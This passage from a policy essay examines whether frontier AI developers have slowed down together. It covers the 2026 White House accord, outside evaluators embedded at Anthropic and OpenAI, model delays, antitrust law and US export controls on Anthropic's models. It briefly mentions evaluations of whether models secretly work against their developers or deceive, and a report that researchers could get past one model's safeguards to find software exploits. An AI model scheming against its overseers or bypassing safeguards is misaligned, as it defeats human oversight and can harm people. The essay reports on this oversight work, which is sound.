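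Historians could improve on this by including joint programmes that allies considered and abandoned. France, Italy and West Germany agreed in 1957 and 1958 to work together on nuclear weapons, but Charles de Gaulle withdrew after coming to power. In the early 1960s the United States proposed a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, then dropped the idea when its allies could not agree. Such programmes leave no test dates or patents to compare, but a study that omits them will make partnership look easier than it is.

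## Whether AI developers have held back together so far

The leading AI companies cooperate on safety, but none of their joint arrangements limits how fast they develop AI. Between September and early December 2026, several of them accepted outside checks on their work, and OpenAI and Anthropic each decided on its own to delay a model.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the employees' letter

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Members fund safety research and compare ways of testing models, and since 2025 they have exchanged information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. None of this restricts how fast they train new models.

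In July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that their employers might be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow the whole field. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that this let people sign without agreeing that the danger was imminent. The letter had 1,224 signatures a day after it appeared and nearly 1,400 by mid-September.

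The letter doesn't commit the signers or their employers to anything. The official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts posted messages supporting it, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, and Altman said the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". This is fairly good evidence that many insiders would welcome a truce if they could trust one, but weaker evidence of what their companies would do, since most signers don't decide when a model starts training.

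The tools the signers want hardly exist. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) explains that the industry would first have to agree on what a slower pace means. This could mean a ceiling on what models can do, a limit on the computing power that goes into new ones, or a rule about how companies divide their resources between running current models and developing the next. By mid-September, few companies had engaged with Amodei's ideas in any detail.

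### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company that trains and deploys advanced models promises four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and afterwards, and keeps them from breaking into other systems.
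- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord has no legal force, and Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not name a common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply with audits of very different quality.

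The accord makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Unlike in a truce, a company's duties don't depend on what its competitors do. Gan's model, described earlier, suggests that the accord won't change the speed of the race.

The accord set no limit on the speed of AI development, which probably helped to attract signatures. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed it although he had disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories acknowledged that turning the controls into law might later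 make sense.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR was at work. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined confidential details from METR's reports but cannot veto the findings, and METR may object publicly to a removal.

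OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo did not say when its work would begin. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

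| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Employee-like access; can publish without approval, subject to redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
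| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. They cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. They may,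 however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but notes that OpenAI linked it to the accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. OpenAI replied to critics that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

All four of OpenAI's assessments concern how models behave and how well the company monitors them. None measures how fast OpenAI is making its models more capable, so the programme could not yet verify compliance with a limit on that speed.

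METR has shown that outsiders can measure how fast a developer's AI is advancing. In a separate review from mid-August to late October, it examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. It also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

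Anthropic, whose head was calling for a slowdown, had therefore been speeding up. But the estimate covers a year, most of it before Amodei's essay of 12 September, so it cannot show whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards. The company did finish training an unreleased model in September or October.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help other developers move faster. Readers can see METR's estimate but can't check much of the reasoning behind it. That may be a tolerable compromise for a truce, because competitors need to know how fast a company is moving, but telling them how it does so would help them catch up. Competitors would still have to trust the evaluator. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but the companies choose their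 assessors and provide access to their models.

### What the companies held back

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company gave up a product it could have sold, but this is poor evidence that developers are holding back together. A careful company would withdraw a model that failed its tests even if it had no competitors.

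On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from a vast body of data. As an experiment, when a new model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable, but safety and security research is exempt. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

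The 14-day wait comes closest to limiting speed, because it restricts the use of AI to build better AI, which METR considers the main cause of the acceleration. It is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If the rule had covered all three, Anthropic's capability researchers would have had to work with an older model for up to six weeks in those four months. How much the wait slows Anthropic depends on how much better each new model is than the one before.

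Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research. However, its prospectus, filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public, already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the post accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. Anthropic kept releasing products too, including two new models on 9 November.

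Anthropic had already held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026, and may have given up more by doing so. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead.

Google's conduct shows that one company's restraint can have little effect on another. The head of its AI laboratory supported Amodei's call in September, but by 18 November the company had released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A count of releases is a crude measure of speed, since a company can build several products from closely related work, and Google had probably done much of the training before the call. Still, the count makes it hard to argue that the call led to a general slowdown in product releases. It cannot show how Google responded to Anthropic's training delay, because the delay became widely known only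 on 30 November.

### How much time six weeks buys

The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland published the group's response to Amodei's essay the day after the essay appeared. The estimate comes from a forecasting model that depends on assumptions about how research turns into capability, and nobody has observed the effect directly. If it is right, each week of delayed training would postpone those capabilities by less than half a day.

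A simple calculation, which is not the group's own method, shows how a company can lose much less time than it waits. Suppose nine-tenths of its progress comes from research that continues during the wait. Then it loses only 4.2 of the 42 days. If it recovers half of that by using the idle chips for other experiments, the net delay is 2.1 days. A result of this size is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research does continue.

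The estimate covers only time, but the delay has other purposes. If better security during those six weeks prevented a rival from stealing the model's weights, it could protect months of Anthropic's lead. Better alignment work could make the next model safer even if it arrived on almost the same day. But the delay would barely slow the field as a whole. Lifland would prefer companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China, and to resume only if the talks fail, as slowly as they safely can.

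### What competition law allows

American competition law helps explain why companies have slowed down separately, since separate delays involve no agreement. The employees' letter is safe because the Supreme Court protects joint requests to the government, even when granting them would reduce competition.

Agreements between the companies are riskier, and the risk depends on their subject. Competitors can usually share test methods or warn one another about a vulnerability. But if the companies used the accord's regular meetings to agree on release dates, or on how much computing power each may use for training, courts could condemn that as an agreement to limit output, like the joint pause that Felstead considered. Trump's signature on the accord would not protect them, because a president's approval does not make a cartel lawful. Leicht adds that some people say the president could use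 antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

Congress has made exceptions to antitrust law before. A 1984 law on joint research, which covered the chip industry consortium SEMATECH, requires courts to weigh a research venture's benefits against its harms. It limits damages to the actual loss if the partners have notified the government. The law would suit a shared safety laboratory but not a pause, because it doesn't protect companies that agree to do less.

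The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors to meet a threat to national defence, and gives companies that follow an approved agreement a defence against antitrust claims. A president could try to use the act to get AI developers to agree to a common limit on the pace of development without new legislation. But Congress wrote it mainly to secure supplies, and a court might doubt that it covers a slowdown.

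A new exemption would be clearer. It could allow companies to discuss limits on training speed and the use of AI in AI research, with officials present, while still prohibiting discussion of prices or customers. An American exemption would not bind European competition authorities, who can act against agreements that affect their own markets. Any company could also refuse to join, so Amodei would rather have a law that binds them all. His outline includes the waiting period and would let the government block models it considers unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

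Companies have not taken some steps that the law allows. Any of them could adopt a 14-day wait on its own, or let evaluators read its internal messages and measure the speed of its research.

### What would count as evidence in 2027

The record since September suggests that some companies will accept checks jointly and short delays on their own. It does not show that they would refuse a common speed limit, because Amodei proposed one less than three months ago and the law discourages them from agreeing to it. It also does not show that one company's restraint leads others to hold back.

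The strongest evidence will come from cases where restraint puts a company at a disadvantage. If a competitor overtakes Anthropic in 2027 and Anthropic keeps its 14-day wait, that would be better evidence of commitment than the wait's first few months. If a second company adopts a similar wait and says it did so because Anthropic had, restraint would have begun to spread. Evidence against commitment would include a company shortening its wait after a rival's release, or reclassifying capability research as safety research to avoid the wait.

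Companies could make it much easier to believe that they delayed training out of caution by giving evaluators their planned training dates in advance. The evaluators could later confirm that a date had moved, and why, without publishing the schedule. This would distinguish deliberate restraint from ordinary technical delays, which a company might be tempted to present as caution.

METR's measure of speed could also be used to test whether companies are holding back together, if several of them allowed it. For example, evaluators might find capability growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate at three companies in January, and at 1.2 times by the end of the year. A shortage of chips or a run of failed experiments could also cause that slowdown, so the evaluators would have to check that the companies had slowed by choice. If only one company slowed, that would show restraint by that company alone.

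OpenAI's short projects with Apollo and Transluce will probably end during 2027. Renewing them with access to more employees and to data on research speed would bring the company closer to keeping Altman's promise. If OpenAI let them lapse, or removed estimates of research speed from the reports, competitors would have less reason to trust any limit it accepted.

A change in the law would be the clearest test. If Congress allowed the companies to agree on a limit to how fast they develop AI and they still did not, competition law could no longer explain the lack of an agreement. If Congress imposed a limit and they obeyed it, that would be evidence that a government can make its own developers slow down, but not that they would have agreed to slow down without being required to.

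## Who counts as trusted, and whether they stay trustworthy

Whether a developer counts as trusted depends on who is judging. An American official and a Brazilian one could accept every probability in the worked example and still want different plans, because they expect different things from an American victory.

The example first assumed that a safe win by the trusted developer harms nobody. If the judge expects it to do harm h, the lone sprinter's expected loss is 0.30 + 0.07v + 0.63h and the slower coalition's is 0.23 + 0.21v + 0.56h. The coalition is then the better plan when

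v < 0.5 + h/2.

The table applies this to four judges, with invented values.

| Who is judging | v (loss if the rival wins) | h (harm if the trusted side wins) | Loss, lone sprinter | Loss, coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official of the trusted side | 0.8 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.398 |
| An ally with doubts | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.545 | 0.566 |
| A country that expects the same treatment from either winner | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.860 | 0.846 |
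| The rival's government | 0 | 0.8 | 0.804 | 0.678 |

A country that expects the same from either winner prefers the slower plan at every v below 1, because the two plans then differ only in their risk of disaster. Sprinting makes sense only to someone who trusts the leader much more than the rival.

Trust also covers competence, which some insiders doubt their own companies have. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models can no longer be released safely. Some want to stop training new ones. These doubts concern r, the developer's risk of causing a disaster.

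Opinion surveys can measure this trust only if their wording separates the options. Someone who agrees that the United States should lead in AI may want it to lead alone, to lead with allies, or to also make an agreement with China. A useful survey would make people choose among these options and ask Canadians and Brazilians the same question.

### A decisive advantage in any hands

Arguments for racing often conflate the claim that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage with the claim that it would be good for the United States to have that advantage. Mateusz separates the two in a 2025 post written at the research group Convergence Analysis. Evidence for the first claim does not support the second.

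A government's good behaviour before it gains a decisive advantage is weak evidence that it would behave well afterwards. People who expect the United States to stay trustworthy can point to its elections, courts and voluntary alliances. But the American government has always needed soldiers to obey, taxpayers to pay and allies to provide bases, and any of them can refuse. A decisive advantage would remove much of that dependence. The same reasoning applies to a company, or to a coalition that acts as a unit.

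Mateusz also doubts that an advantage this large is achievable. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the governments it wanted. Imposing its values on China at an acceptable moral cost would take unprecedented power. If that is right, h and v are both smaller. It is hard to argue both that a Chinese lead would mean domination and that an American lead would be too limited to abuse.

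### What members need in order to check one another

Advocates of a coalition reply that several members can restrain one another. How well this works depends on what one member can do alone. Suppose five countries each have an independent 5% chance of coming under a government that would use the technology to dominate others. If one country leads alone, the danger is 5%. If all five share the lead and any of them can use the technology by itself, the danger is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If at least three must act together, it falls to about 0.1%.

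The same five countries can therefore be more than four times as dangerous as a lone leader or about one-fortieth as dangerous. Treating the members' risks as independent is optimistic, since one crisis could frighten them all into the same abuse. A 2% chance of that raises the safer arrangement's risk from 0.1% to about 2.1%, which is still less than half the lone leader's risk.

Shared control has to be physical as well as legal. A voting rule does little if one member hosts all the machines and can ignore the result. For this reason, Forethought's proposal would put half the computing power outside the United States and divide the model weights.

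Members also need a right to leave. If a dissatisfied member would lose everything by leaving, the others can ignore its objections. But a member that leaves with a working copy of the system becomes another competitor, as Britain did after the atomic partnership broke up. One compromise would let a departing member keep its chips and switch off the machines on its territory, but not take the model weights. That would make its threat to leave credible, but would also let any member disrupt the project.

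Neither arrangement protects countries outside the coalition. Five members who watch one another closely could still agree to dominate everyone else and divide the gains. Outsiders would need their own inspectors, or at least inspectors free to publish what they found. The project would have to admit these inspectors without exposing its secrets to theft.

Whether the coalition is better than a lone leader can depend on how well these safeguards work. The careful lone leader described earlier had a 15% disaster risk. At v = 0.5, if sharing control removes all of a monopoly's harm, the coalition is better than that leader when the harm is above about 0.18. That threshold rises to about 0.28 if sharing removes only half the harm, and to about 0.66 if it removes none. Few people who trust the leader at all would put the harm as high as 0.66.

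### The charge that pacing serves incumbents

Many critics of Amodei's plan distrust the companies that would carry it out. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means getting the government to write rules in an industry's favour. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to be more open about safety, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit the whole industry.

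Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei's September essay, in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly that wanted to suspend antitrust law and form a cartel. He also objected that their preferred evaluators would police competitors who were far from the frontier. Against the November plan, he argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can absorb but businesses that adapt many small models cannot.

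The arithmetic partly supports him. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.04% of revenue at a company with sales of $50 billion and 20% at one with sales of $100 million.

Amodei had given his answer in August, in an exchange with the investor Gavin Baker. He said that rules can place heavier burdens on the most advanced companies, and that SB 53 and an earlier California bill, SB 1047, both exempted developers below certain revenue or training thresholds, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejects claim AI regulation would concentrate power*. He also argued that AI concentrates power even without regulation, because advanced models need so much computing power. Sacks was unpersuaded and replied that regulation often results from rich industry groups convincing the government to write the rules they want, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei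 defends AI warnings* (2026) reports.

An exemption protects startups but does little for a challenger just above the threshold, which may be the company most likely to threaten the leaders. It also creates a safety risk. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that users can download and strip of their safeguards.

A speed limit affects competition differently from an audit. A wait before using a much stronger model holds back the company with the strongest model most, and gives the others time to catch up. That is an odd request from a market leader that only wants to protect its position. But a limit that binds everyone also spares the leading companies the expense of racing while they keep selling their existing products. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing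 commercial advantage". He meant this as a reason for companies to accept the plan, but a critic can read it as their motive for proposing it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, by contrast, wants tougher regulation. He thinks Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions first, and he calls the plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". He is most persuasive on embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff beside them will eventually apply for jobs there, and that the money to match staff salaries will come from people who are deeply invested in the company.

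Others object to the evaluators' connections to Anthropic. According to The American Conservative, METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. These ties give METR reasons to be lenient with Anthropic, but its October review faulted the company's public risk report. The magazine also says that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

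Amodei's November essay answers part of Karpf's objection by asking Congress to make evaluators compulsory. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that obeying the new law should not shield a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas. A company seeking shelter from competition and liability would be unlikely to ask for either provision.

Anthropic's draft bill gave critics more to object to. It would have overridden some state laws on AI safety, and it leaked in the autumn after the company had shared it with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended it in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino said that any override should be narrow and come with a strong federal standard, and that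 the company would revise the text to make the states' role clearer. Mowshowitz, who wants strict regulation, did not think the draft's standard was strong enough to justify overriding state laws. A bill is better evidence than an essay of what a company will settle for, and under this one states would have given up more than Amodei's essay later suggested they should.

Whether AI companies sincerely fear disaster matters less than either side of the dispute supposes. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", and Karpf largely agrees. But even a company that truly fears disaster will find the rules it already follows more reasonable than the ones it does not. That bias is a good reason to have someone else write the rules, as Noah (2026) also urges in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and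 a Very Wrong Way*, but it does not justify having no rules.

### The race with China as a sales pitch

Opponents of regulation have commercial interests too. Sacks has invested in Meta, Amazon and xAI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article, which draws on a forthcoming paper by its author and several colleagues, describes how technology companies have used rivalry with China to get what they want from Washington.

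Companies have used the prospect of a Chinese lead to resist regulation. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before release.

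Companies have used the rivalry with China to ask for money and favours. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response. It brought up China in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data.

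A government that accepts that it is in a race still has to decide what would help it win, and companies have used the rivalry between the United States and China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites it as a reason to stop selling advanced chips to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, has argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

Transformer's article gives examples but does not measure how often the argument changed a vote. It discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic. The examples still show that a politician who hears about the race from a company should ask what the company stands to gain.

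### The case that the rival is hostile

The belief that China is a hostile racer could be true even if it is useful to lobbyists. It combines two claims, that China is trying to build AGI first and that it would use a decisive lead against others, and each needs different evidence.

Transformer's evidence counts against the first claim. China's main AI strategy, AI+, aims to spread AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The country's five-year plan, published in March 2026, says only that it will "explore development paths" towards general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state project would need to do. The heads of several Chinese companies do say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American competitors.

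None of this shows what the Chinese government would do with a lead won by its companies. Anthropic, which is an interested party, argues that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms that govern AI. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic likewise told a Senate committee that the choice was between democratic and authoritarian values (Chhabra, 2025).

Franklin (2026) considers fear of the Chinese Communist Party's motives broadly reasonable, which is more telling because he argues against the race and wants governments to work with China on safety. He objects that winning would not remove the danger, because China would probably hurry to catch up.

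China's treatment of its own citizens is fairly strong evidence of how it would use advanced AI at home but weaker evidence that it would try to rule other countries, and v includes both. A Taiwanese official has reason to put v close to 1, while a Brazilian official might reasonably put it much lower.

### Allies and the American lead

A coalition needs members who are willing to rely on its strongest state. That willingness became harder to assume during Trump's second term. Franklin writes that Trump's attempts to take over Greenland exposed a rift between the United States and its European allies. In January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke about how "middle powers" (countries with some influence that are not superpowers) should act in a changing world.

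Franklin sees an opportunity in looser ties between Britain and the United States, because China might then be more willing to listen to Britain on AI. China had good reason to distrust Britain on the subject after it joined AUKUS, the 2021 military pact with the United States and Australia. The middle powers could also impose safety rules on any model sold in their markets, whichever country built it. Franklin admits that the argument needs "a heavy dose of hope".

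Countries outside the American alliances have been wary of dependence for longer. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes a study of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies over a decade. The Southeast Asian group ASEAN works with the United States, China and India. It also develops its own cybersecurity capacity, because a country that runs critical infrastructure entirely on one power's AI gives that power leverage over its decisions. The African Union insists on helping to write global rules. Policy documents are an imperfect guide to conduct, since a government can praise independence and still buy the best American model.

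These countries' wariness of dependence is a problem for plans that recruit outsiders by offering access to the coalition's AI, because the supplier can withdraw that access. Chips, trained staff and a share of the profits are harder to take back, but O'Keefe worries that members might leave with what they were given.

### When Washington restricted Anthropic's models

The American government can withdraw access quickly. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the rule covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, so it applied to users in Canada as well as China.

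Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. An Associated Press report, carried by Broadband Breakfast as *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), called the government's controls its most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI.

The government had a safety reason, because an American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit those flaws. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a regulation meant to stop goods from reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mondaq calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export.

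On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule for Mythos 5. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after talks with the government. Altman accepted the need for thorough testing but said he did not like the idea of the government picking the customers.

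In practice, the Commerce Secretary decided who was trusted. One letter took two leading models offline within hours, which is some evidence that a government could enforce a common rule on its own companies. But the order restricted who could use the models and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones, so limiting how fast companies develop models would need different powers.

The episode is less encouraging for partners abroad. An American company can promise a British hospital or a Japanese ministry lasting access to its models, but the US government can cut off that access overnight. Allies that want a stronger guarantee would need model weights and data centres under their own control, or a treaty that binds the US government.

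Cimino said Anthropic's draft bill was meant to make the Commerce Department ask a federal court before blocking a dangerous model and support the request with an independent evaluator's assessment. That would protect a company from an arbitrary order better than the June letter did, but it would not give the company's foreign partners a vote.
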